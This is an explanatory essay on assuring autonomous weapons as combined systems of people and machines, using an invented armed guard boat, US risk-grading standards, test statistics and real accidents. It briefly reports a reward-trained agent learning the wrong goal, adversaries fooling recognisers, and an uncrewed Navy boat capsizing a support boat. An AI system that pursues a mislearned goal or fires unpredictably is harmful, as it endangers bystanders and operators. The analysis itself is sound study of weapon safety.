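# Assuring lethal autonomous weapons as systems of people and machines

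## Autonomous weapons, assurance and the people involved

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's shipborne close-in guns date from the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person could, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. Some older systems stay close to their users and aim at simple targets such as incoming shells. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that newer systems move around more, sometimes work in swarms, and have to recognise far more complicated targets.

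An autonomous weapon doesn't need an operator to intervene after activation, but many people act before activation, and some act during and after it. Assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. With an autonomous weapon, it is difficult to settle what counts as the system. It could be just the machine that fires, or the machine together with the people, procedures and organisations around it, which affect one another and jointly produce a result. Engineers call this larger whole a socio-technical system.

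### One weapon, three definitions

*Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, describes the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI. After activation, the Harpy flies over a large area of land until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It needs no link to a remote operator, but its makers restrain it with a time limit and a geographical boundary.

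The Harpy is clearly autonomous under the American definition given above, which comes from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The department reserves the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel or "any enemy radar in this valley" does not.

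The Red Cross reaches the same conclusion by considering the weapon's user. Enemark notes that it adopted a definition similar to the American one in 2021. The year before, its staff had worked with a Stockholm peace research institute on *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) trace the problem with these weapons to how they are triggered. The surroundings set the weapon off, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. For example, someone who launches a Harpy cannot tell which radar it will hit or who will be near it.

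Britain's older definition of "autonomous" seems to exclude the Harpy. It required a system to be capable of understanding higher-level intent and deciding a course of action without depending on human oversight. A munition that homes on a radio signal has no such understanding, so it seems to be only "automated", which in British usage, Army Technology reports, meant that a system follows programmed rules to a predictable outcome. Enemark suspects that this strict reading lay behind the Ministry of Defence's statement that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. That statement commits the ministry to little if nobody can yet build a weapon that meets the definition.

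The Lords committee complained in December 2023 that Britain had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon. It proposed one close to the American wording, but in February 2024 the government declined to adopt that or any other official definition.

Its reasons appear in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). Ministers feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. They also objected that the proposed wording considered only what a machine could do at one point in its life and ignored the controls people had placed on it. The second objection has some force, since using the same machine can be tolerable under one set of controls and reckless under another. The ministry still says that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK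 MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*), but without a definition it is hard to tell what that rules out.

States meeting in Geneva reached a shared description in September 2026. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers built it for, and that the description includes a weapon that selects its own targets from within a class. On that reading, the Harpy probably counts if its attack on a radar can kill people nearby. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out a difficulty with the phrase about components operating together. Different sensors in a network may find the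 target at different times, so it is not always possible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon. Anyone who wants to assure "the system" must first define which components belong to it.

### A boat at an anchorage

In an invented case, a navy has supply ships at anchor off a coast from which small craft have attacked before. It puts an armed uncrewed boat on guard for six hours. The boat is allowed to fire on fast attack craft (small, quick naval vessels with guns or missiles) inside a square of sea 10 km on a side. Fishing boats work in the same area. A supervisor on one of the anchored ships watches the boat's sensor picture and can order it to stop.

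The boat is autonomous under the American definition because people have specified only a type of vessel, "fast attack craft", and not particular vessels. Its job is also harder than that of a gun that shoots down missiles, because few innocent objects fly at a warship at missile speed, while a fishing boat speeding home with two big outboard engines can look much like an attacker. Time is also short, since a craft travelling at 40 knots crosses the whole box in about eight minutes.

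Boulanin and colleagues sort the available controls into three kinds. The first limits the weapon itself, as the boat's box, six-hour limit and permitted target type do. The second controls the surroundings, as a radio warning that keeps fishermen away would. The third works through human–machine interaction, as the supervisor's stop order does.

### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions, leads to harm. On the boat, one hazard is that the gun is armed while the software has a fishing vessel labelled as an attack craft. Nobody is hurt yet, but harm follows if the vessel is in range and the supervisor does not step in. Engineers look for hazards because they can often remove them before the conditions for an accident arise.

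A hypothetical example shows how the risk depends on people as well as software. Suppose that 20 fishing boats cross the box in each six-hour watch, that the software mislabels one in 1,000 of them, and that the supervisor stops nine out of ten of the attacks that would follow. The expected number of wrongful attacks per watch is then 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in every 500 watches. With four watches a day, that is one about every four months. If the supervisor is tired or badly trained and stops only half of the attacks, the same software produces one wrongful attack in every 100 watches, or one every 25 days. Only the mislabelling rate depends on the machine alone. The number of boats depends on where and when a commander draws the box, and the share of attacks stopped depends on the supervisor.

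A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The boat's safety case might start with the claim that wrongful attacks will be rarer than a stated limit, break this into claims about the software, the supervisor and the fishing traffic, and support each with trial results. Because the argument is specific to a use and an environment, a sound case for this anchorage would prove very little about a crowded harbour.

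Someone has to formally accept the residual risk, which is the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. British practice asks for this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", though a risk can meet that standard and still be too high for anyone to accept. The standard comes from workplace law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of a precaution, and excused an employer from the precaution only where the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under this test, the boat would clearly need a second camera if it halved the mislabelling for a modest price. A crewed escort is harder to judge, because it would protect the fishermen by exposing sailors to enemy fire, and the coal board did not have to consider an enemy.

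### Safe, lawful, effective

Whether a weapon is safe, whether its use is lawful and whether it works are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A weapon can pass on any one of these and fail on another. Using a boat whose gun never fires harms no fishermen and breaks no law, but it leaves the supply ships undefended. A boat with a faulty battery beside its ammunition may be used lawfully to sink attack craft for months and then kill the mechanics who service it. A boat that sinks fishing vessels as ordered is working, but the officer who gave the order has committed a war crime.

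Armed forces give the questions to different specialists. A US memorandum of October 2026 on weapons against drones, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, separates the weapons safety review from the legal review. The services need not repeat the safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers generally have ten days for the legal review once they have the information they need. A state's legal review of a new weapon, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties, determines whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, but it cannot settle whether a particular attack is lawful.

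The questions depend on one another. The US Department of Defense wants unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and its directive rules out minimising risk by never engaging targets. A judgement about safety therefore includes one about effectiveness. It also includes a legal judgement, because the department's unintended engagements include harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war allows, as well as force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack.

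"Safe" has an unusual meaning here because weapons, unlike lifts, are made to hurt people. Safety for a weapon has to mean that it causes only harm that its users intended and could justify, so it depends on their intentions as well as on what the machine does.

Errors can harm three groups. Most officers think first of the weapon's own side, which includes the crew of a friendly launch that strays into the box, the mechanics, and the sailors on the supply ships, who are in danger both if the boat fires at them and if it fails to fire at an attacker. The second group is civilians. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in what was reportedly the war's first documented case of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. The third group, and the easiest to forget,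 is enemies who have stopped fighting. The law protects a crew that has surrendered, or that is wounded or in the water, but a fast attack craft with its engines off and its crew's hands raised still has the same hull as one that is attacking. Enemark finds a similar weakness in the Harpy, which apparently cannot call off its attack when people unexpectedly come near the radar.

### From requirement to disposal

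Long before the boat reaches the anchorage, naval staff write down what they want from it. If they list attack craft but leave out fishing boats, every later stage starts with that omission. Designers then choose the sensors and training images, and decide what the supervisor's screen shows and what the boat does if its radio link drops.

The choice of what a display shows can contribute to deaths years later. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, but members of the crew reported a descending one with a military signal. The official investigation blamed human error under stress. *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, reports that the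 display gave the aircraft's altitude but not its rate of change, so the crew had to work that out in their heads or by hand during a firefight. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate, but the designers left it out.

Testers decide which waters, weather and enemy tricks the boat must face, and what counts as a pass. Buyers decide whether the results are good enough to pay for, and on what terms the supplier must hand over data and fix faults. The commander decides whether to use the boat here, where to draw the box, how long the watch lasts and whether to warn the fishermen. Operators launch the boat, watch it, stop it if they must, and report anything strange. Maintainers clean the lenses, calibrate the radar and load new software, so the boat at the anchorage differs slightly from the one that passed its trials. The US Department of Defense therefore calls for fresh testing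 after changes, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. When the boat is disposed of, somebody has to make the ammunition safe and decide whether to reuse the old software in the next boat.

The UK Government counts as human involvement the testing and operator training before a weapon is used, the setting of limits and monitoring during use, and the investigations and system updates afterwards. This list fairly reflects how the work of many people shapes the result. It also means that "a human was involved" can be true of almost any weapon, including one that nobody could have stopped.

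### Who creates a risk, who accepts it, who suffers it

Some people in this chain create the danger, others may accept it, and others are exposed to it. The engineer whose training images contained too few local fishing boats helps create it, as does the commander who draws the box across a fishing ground. In British defence, the person who accepts it can be a duty holder, a named person who answers for risk to life from an activity and may accept that risk up to a set level. The fishermen are exposed to the danger without having agreed to it, and very likely nobody has told them that the boat is there. The Lieber Institute's essay includes those whom a system may affect among the people its designers should consult, which is good advice but hard to follow off a hostile coast.

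The distinction matters because a safeguard can move risk from one group to another without reducing it. Suppose the navy sets the boat to require more certainty about a target before firing. The boat will kill fewer fishermen by mistake, but more attackers will reach the supply ships. An officer who accepts "the risk" of the boat is choosing between the fishermen and the ships' crews, and may belong to neither group. Because so many people each create a little of the danger, there may also be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a death, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

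People disagree about what must be assured before the boat may go on watch. One view is that engineers can certify the machine, much as they do an aircraft part, by showing that its error rate is low enough for a stated job. Another, close to the Lieber Institute's, is that only the whole arrangement of boat, supervisor, training, orders and updates can be assured, because errors arise between the parts as well as inside them. Others would make commanders responsible for the risk. They argue that an officer who knows the mission can best weigh the danger to fishermen against the danger to ships and can answer for the choice. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people and to restrict the rest, a demand it repeated in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding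 treaty* (2026).

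## The view that the weapon itself can be certified

Armed forces already certify dangerous products. A naval shell, for example, must survive rough handling, and its fuze must stay unarmed until the shell is well clear of the gun. Engineers write down these requirements, work out how the shell might fail to meet them, and fire enough samples to trust the design. The navy then approves the type, so it doesn't need to approve each shell separately. Some people think an autonomous weapon should go through the same process. The navy would state what the armed boat must fire on and what it must leave alone. Engineers would look for ways it could go wrong, and testers would run it against real and simulated vessels. The navy would field it if it attacked the wrong people less often than sailors with ordinary guns do.

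This argument rests mainly on the comparison with sailors. Without the uncrewed boat, the supply ships would still need a guard, probably a launch with a machine gun and a tired, frightened crew who have seconds to judge whether a speeding outboard is a threat. If such crews wrongly attack 1 in every 2,000 fishing boats that pass, and the uncrewed boat wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000, a navy that rejects the uncrewed boat on principle accepts five times as many wrongful attacks. If those figures are right, anyone who objects to autonomous weapons needs to explain why the extra attacks are acceptable.

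A machine is also easier to test than a crew. Boats with the same software and sensors should behave in much the same way, so the navy can learn something about all of them by testing one. Testers can replay an encounter that went wrong, change one detail and see whether the boat still fires. Engineers can correct a fault across the whole fleet, whereas a crew that has learned from a near miss takes the lesson with it when it rotates home. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists it as a difficulty that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Someone who wants to certify the machine could fairly call that shift an advantage, because designers, developers and testers have time to find errors that the user may have no time to catch.

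The figures this argument depends on are hard to get. To calculate how often its sailors wrongly attack fishing boats, a navy has to count the boats that passed unharmed as well as those the sailors shot at, but incident reports cover only the second group. A weapon with a lower error rate can also cause more deaths if it is used more often. If uncrewed boats are so cheap that the navy sends ten where it used to send one crewed launch, they will make twice as many wrongful attacks even with a fifth of the crew's error rate.

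### How American engineers grade a risk

American engineers would grade the boat's hazards with MIL-STD-882, the US military standard for system safety. The edition in force is 882E as amended in September 2023, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A standards catalogue lists it as active, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, still refers to it.

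The basic text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment to this text added civilian harm to the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements that engineers must carry through into a design. Hales lists no change to the tables for grading risk.

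The addition is important for a weapon that picks its own targets. Any engineer would recognise an exploding battery as a mishap, but a gun that hits the boat it aimed at looks more like a weapon working correctly, even if the people aboard turn out to be fishermen. The 2012 wording arguably covered those deaths already, because nobody intended them, but the addition makes it harder for a programme to leave them out.

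Engineers grade each hazard separately for severity and probability. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, Marginal if it could injure someone enough to make them miss a day's work, and Negligible below that. A mishap that could kill one fisherman therefore gets the same severity grade as one that could kill 200 ferry passengers.

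The two grades together give a level of risk. The numbers in the left-hand column are examples from an appendix.

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
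| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether. Short of that, a hazard that could kill never gets below Medium.

The bands are less scientific than they look. Remote covers a thousandfold range, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold range. According to slides from a 2005 conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, an American trade body, a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to go down in even steps. The figure of one in a million came from the munitions field and was attractive because it seemed unapproachable.

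### The fishing-boat hazard in the matrix

If the boat's gun is armed while its software has mislabelled a fishing vessel, the severity is Catastrophic, because a burst of fire would probably kill someone. The probability level depends on whether the engineers calculate the chance per fishing boat, per watch or over a longer period. With the earlier figures (20 fishing boats a watch, 1 in 1,000 mislabelled, and a supervisor who stops nine attacks in ten), the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 in 10,000 for each fishing boat that passes, which is Remote and makes the risk Serious. For each six-hour watch, the chance is about 1 in 500, which is Occasional and makes the risk High. Over 500 watches, or about four months of continuous guard, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^500, or about 63%, which is Frequent and also makes the risk High.

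All three figures describe the same boat. Under the appendix, engineers can measure exposure in missile firings, flight hours, years of service or the life of one item. The verbal definitions in the main text refer to the life of an item, which suggests using the last and worst figure. But a programme manager can still make the risk look a grade smaller, without changing anything at the anchorage, by measuring it per passing boat.

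A risk's grade determines who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the component acquisition executive, the senior buyer for an armed service, accepts High risks. An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reports that in November 2025 the Pentagon announced a reorganisation of the program executive offices into "portfolio acquisition executives", who presumably now accept Serious risks. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. For the decision to field the boat, that representative is a command that speaks for its operators, and the fishermen have no equivalent representative.

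Before anyone signs, the engineers have to try to reduce the risk, and 882E ranks the ways to do so by effectiveness. The best is a design without the hazard, perhaps an unarmed boat that blocks attackers' path. The next best is a design change that makes the harm smaller or rarer. The third is an added device that interrupts the accident, such as a lock that stops the gun firing at any vessel that broadcasts a civilian identity signal. Alarms rank fourth, and training, procedures and signs rank last. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone where somebody could die. A radio notice to the fishermen is therefore among the weakest safeguards, though it costs almost nothing and a navy might well think of it first.

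### Grading software by its control

The matrix requires a probability, but the Department of Defense doubts that engineers can provide one for software. In its 2012 text, the department says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers therefore grade software by the severity of the harm it could cause and by how much control it has.

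Software falls into five categories of control. In the highest, "autonomous", the software controls dangerous hardware, and no person or system can reliably detect a fault and step in before harm occurs. "Semi-autonomous" software also controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. In the third category, a person or another system has to complete the software's command, and independent backups cover each hazardous condition. Software in the fourth category only informs an operator, who does not need to act on the information to avoid a mishap. Software in the fifth does not affect safety.

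882E therefore gives "autonomous" a second American meaning, besides the one in the Pentagon's weapons directive. Under 882E, the boat's category depends on whether the supervisor could intervene in time. A craft that takes eight minutes to cross the whole box probably gives the supervisor enough time, but one that the boat first detects at 1 km, approaching at 40 knots, arrives in under 50 seconds.

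Where a death is possible, the top two categories require the most demanding work. The programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. In the third category it may skip the code analysis. A manager who leaves any of the most demanding work undone must either pay for it or ask for acceptance of a High risk. The procedure refers the omission to a senior official but does not forbid the weapon.

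Another, optional appendix lets engineers grade a software defect by counting the safeguards left after it occurs. The risk is High if no independent lock or human action remains to prevent a death, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. If the software mislabels a fishing boat at the anchorage, only the supervisor can stop the gun from firing on it, so the risk is Serious. The identity-signal lock would lower it to Medium. The method is quick, but it gives a supervisor at the end of a night watch the same weight as a fresh one.

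### Assuring a component that learned its job

Analysing code helps when programmers wrote the rules. The behaviour of a neural network that recognises ships depends instead on a very large number of values that training has adjusted, so an engineer could study every line of the surrounding program without learning how the network tells a trawler from a gunboat. At a 2023 National Defense Industrial Association conference, one speaker noted that 882E contained no guidance on machine learning.

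Engineers try to fill this gap with a structured argument, much like a safety case. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework of claims for American defence AI, intended to get useful systems into service quickly without overlooking critical risks. For the boat's ship recogniser, the argument would need claims about training data, required performance, limits on use and checks during operation.

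The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives detailed rules for the data. Developers train the model on a training set and tune it with a validation set from the same population. They share a test set with the testers so that both groups measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent set, which contains no examples from the other sets and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. For the boat, it might hold pictures of fishing craft from a port that the developers never visited, or pictures taken through salt spray. The developers never see this set, because if they can, they will fit the model to it, even unintentionally.

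The performance claim has to distinguish between kinds of mistakes. If 99 of every 100 craft near the anchorage are fishing boats, software that labels everything a fishing boat is 99% accurate but useless as a guard. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a training method that assigns a different penalty to each kind of error. Their example is a driverless car, for which stopping unnecessarily is less serious than hitting a pedestrian. On the boat, setting those penalties means weighing the risk to fishermen against the risk to the ships' crews, which engineers cannot settle on technical grounds.

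Operating limits define the conditions under which the other claims hold, such as daylight, moderate seas and a position inside the 10 km box. Run-time monitors then enforce those limits. A monitor can be a short, conventional program that engineers can analyse line by line, and it can lock the gun when the boat leaves its box or the camera ices over. It can also track the recogniser's uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance from uncertainty that comes from ignorance, only the second of which more data can reduce. An unfamiliar hull should produce the second kind, and the monitor could then hold fire until the supervisor has looked.

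No monitor can catch every mistake. A program that could tell when the recogniser had confidently mislabelled a clear picture of a fishing boat would be a better recogniser, and the navy should use it as one. A monitor also needs a safe response when it detects trouble. A lift can safely stop between floors, but a guard boat that locks its gun leaves the supply ships exposed, and an enemy who learns what triggers the lock will try to trigger it.

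The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, until testers have mature procedures for them. The manual would therefore not cover a boat that had learned its manoeuvres from rewards. Ellis and colleagues give an example of how such learning can go wrong. A programmer may believe that an agent has learned to reach a goal square on a grid, when it has actually learned to go to green squares because the goal was green in training.

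### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the boat has a fixed chance p of wrongly attacking any fishing boat that passes. Its chance of making no mistake in n independent passes is (1 − p)^n. Testers want the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean passes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean passes.

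The true rate may be far below the bound, since a boat that never attacked wrongly would have produced the same record. But the testers cannot rule out a rate just under the bound. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of wrongful attacks in the next 10,000 passes is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A single failure during the trials would raise the number of passes needed to support the same claim to about 47,000.

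Whether this is practical depends on what the navy wants to show. If crews really attack 1 fishing boat in 2,000, about 6,000 clean passes would show that the machine does better. A determined navy could stage that many. At the anchorage's rate of 80 fishing boats a day, 30,000 passes would take one machine 375 days, which is slow but possible.

The matrix's requirement is much stricter if engineers grade the boat over its 500 watches, in which it meets 10,000 fishing boats. To keep the chance of a wrongful attack below 1 in 1,000 over that period, the boat and supervisor together must attack fewer than 1 in 10 million fishing boats. If the supervisor stops nine attacks in ten, the software may mislabel no more than 1 in a million. Showing this would take a clean record of 3 million passes, about a century of traffic at the anchorage, and the risk would still be Serious. Live testing can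 plausibly show that a weapon errs less often than a crew, but not that it almost never errs.

### Why 30,000 trials may be worth far fewer

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that the testers collect 30,000 passes by filming 300 local boats 100 times each. If the software either always recognises a particular hull or never does, they effectively have only 300 trials, and the ceiling is 1 in 100. If passes by the same boat are only partly alike, with a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples gives 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or roughly 600 trials, and a ceiling of about 1 in 200. Failures are also correlated across a fleet that runs identical software, because every boat has the same blind spot at the same time, whereas a tired crew's mistakes are limited to that crew.

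The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. If the boat never errs in good visibility but attacks 1 fishing boat in 100 on rainy nights, trials with 1% of passes on rainy nights would give an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If the navy then sends the boat somewhere with 30% of passes on rainy nights, the rate rises to 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times higher with the same software. Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can give false confidence, because relying on it means assuming that future data will look like past data, and that the danger is greatest where an opponent contests the environment.

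An error rate may not be meaningful against an opponent, because it describes how often the boat fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. If only one approach in a million fools the recogniser, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who finds it can use it every time. The enemy might, for example, tow a fishing net behind an attack craft, or arrange for the boat to kill fishermen in front of a camera. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers therefore measure how well a model resists hostile inputs. These tests are valuable when they find a weakness, but a test that finds none mainly shows that one team did not find a weakness in the time it had.

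When developers retrain the recogniser, it is statistically a new product, and its count of clean passes strictly goes back to zero. According to the manual, even repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may change how it behaves. Testing therefore has to keep up with the updates and continue after the weapon enters service. A navy that updates its boats' software every month cannot run 375 days of trials on each version, but if it stops updating them, the boats will fall behind an enemy who keeps changing tactics.

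Repeated submissions create a subtler problem. Suppose developers submit 20 versions in turn, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of a clean record. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The secret test set does not prevent this if testers reuse it, because developers learn a little about its contents from each pass or fail. The manual helps by requiring the independent set to grow over time.

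Some writers conclude that certification is hopeless. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) states that nobody can fully assure the operational reliability of autonomous weapons, because subsystems interact unpredictably and military operations bring unexpected situations. The review narrowed more than 10,000 search results to 45 articles, but many of these are position papers, and for this claim it cites only one model of drone reliability under attack. The claim is probably true, but it is also true of rifles and helicopters. A certifier only has to show that the boat is reliable enough for a stated job, though trials may not be able to provide the statistical evidence for even that.

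### Simulation, smaller boxes and slow fielding

Defenders of certification have good replies, and the first is that no serious engineer relies on live trials alone. A simulator can quickly run 3 million passes in any mixture of rain, glare and crowded water. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends extensive modelling and simulation, and tests that combine live and virtual elements. But a simulator measures the error rate in a simulated sea. If it draws wet hulls a little too clearly, it does so in every run, so more runs will not average the mistake away. Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving their absence. Testers can use it to search for the conditions in which the boat goes wrong, and then use their scarce live trials to test those conditions.

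Engineers can also test a weapon's components separately. Suppose the gun fires only when a camera system and a radar system both identify an attack craft, and each wrongly does so once in 1,000 passes. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million passes, and testers can support that figure with about 3,000 error-free passes for each system instead of 3 million for the pair. Designers of conventional safety devices have long reasoned this way. The reasoning is weaker for learned components because their errors may not be independent. A fast fishing boat with an odd hull, for example, may confuse both systems at once. If 5% of each system's errors are shared, both will be wrong together at least once in 20,000 passes, or 50 times as often as with independent errors.

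Narrow limits are cheaper and, for this boat, probably more useful. The navy could allow it to fire only in daylight and only at craft that approach the supply ships at more than 25 knots. If only 2 of the 20 fishing boats in a watch ever go that fast, the navy's boat has a tenth as many chances to make a mistake, even with the same recogniser. The gain will be less than tenfold, because fast fishing boats are the ones most easily mistaken for attackers. The limits also make the boat easier to certify, because testers have far fewer conditions to cover. But they make it easier to evade, because an enemy who works them out can come at night or at 24 knots.

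Fielding in stages deals best with the problem of realism. The boat could first sail with its gun locked and record each time it would have fired. Ten boats doing this at similar anchorages would log 30,000 passes in about 38 days, among real fishermen and in real weather. If the record is clean, the navy might let the boats fire with a supervisor's approval for each shot, and later without it. Somebody still has to establish what each recorded vessel was. An enemy who is watching may also save his best tricks until the gun is unlocked, so the last stage always involves some risk that the navy could not measure earlier.

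The later trials test the machine together with the people who use it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a system against its contract, from operational testing, which measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in the planned environment. An operational trial of the boat measures its error rate with a particular kind of supervisor, so the navy cannot assume that the rate will hold after it changes the crew, the training or the length of the watch.

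## The view that the whole system of people and machines must be assured

An operational trial tests one combination of boat, crew and training. Some safety engineers and lawyers think the navy should examine the combination from the start, because parts that each work properly can still cause an accident together. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on analysing such systems, give an example from naval aviation. Some Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed orders and the software had worked as designed, but apparently nobody knew about the substitution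 rule.

### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers usually study a complicated machine part by part, estimating how often each part fails and combining the figures. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. Engineers must also be able to study the interactions between parts two parts at a time. These assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical equipment, but they often fail when software and people share the work.

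They could easily fail for the boat and its supervisor. The earlier figures gave 0.002 expected wrongful attacks per watch. Suppose engineers halve the mislabelling rate to 1 in 2,000, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees a mistake, pays less attention and stops six wrongful attacks in ten instead of nine. The expected number then doubles to 20 × 0.0005 × 0.4 = 0.004, even though an engineer who tested the software alone would have recorded an improvement.

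A safeguard can also mislead the people who rely on it. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway, and aircraft software prevents pilots from using them in the air. Leveson and Thomas report that a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The reversers stayed shut, but the pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment. A similar accident could happen at the anchorage if a monitor locked the boat's gun while the gunners on the supply ships held their fire because they expected the boat to shoot.

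The US Navy had an accident of this kind with a drone boat in a Californian harbour in June 2025. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing several unarmed drones out to sea with engines in neutral and autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone a message that unlocked its autonomy mode. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it could not do while tied to a towboat. The drone sped away, swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. For reasons that remain unclear, it then turned back towards the captain, and another crew steered in between. The episode took about three minutes.

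Keeping 80 metres away is a sensible rule in open water, and software that obeyed it there would probably have passed a test. The rule became dangerous when the drone was on a tow rope and somebody on the dock made a mistake. The published accounts differ slightly on the cause. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command". Reuters reported in August 2025 that a person with direct knowledge blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. Some component may therefore have been faulty too.

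Someone who favours certifying the machine could fairly object that a lock that one stray message can open is a bad lock. But to foresee the danger, an engineer would have had to consider the lock, the tow rope and the dock operator together. The repairs dealt with both the machine and the people. According to Isegoria, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently.

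### Regan's argument about military AI

Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, applies this way of thinking to armed forces in the Lieber Institute's essay. Regan starts with AI that only suggests targets and leaves people to decide whether to strike them, as Israel has used it in Gaza. Even then, human approval may be a weak safeguard. Some observers argue that orders to strike as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible, left operators less able to consider other information. The operators may then have assumed that the software's apparently scientific choice was reason enough to attack. The harm also depends on the level of confidence required before the software labels someone a militant, and on whether operators notice that conditions no longer match its training data.

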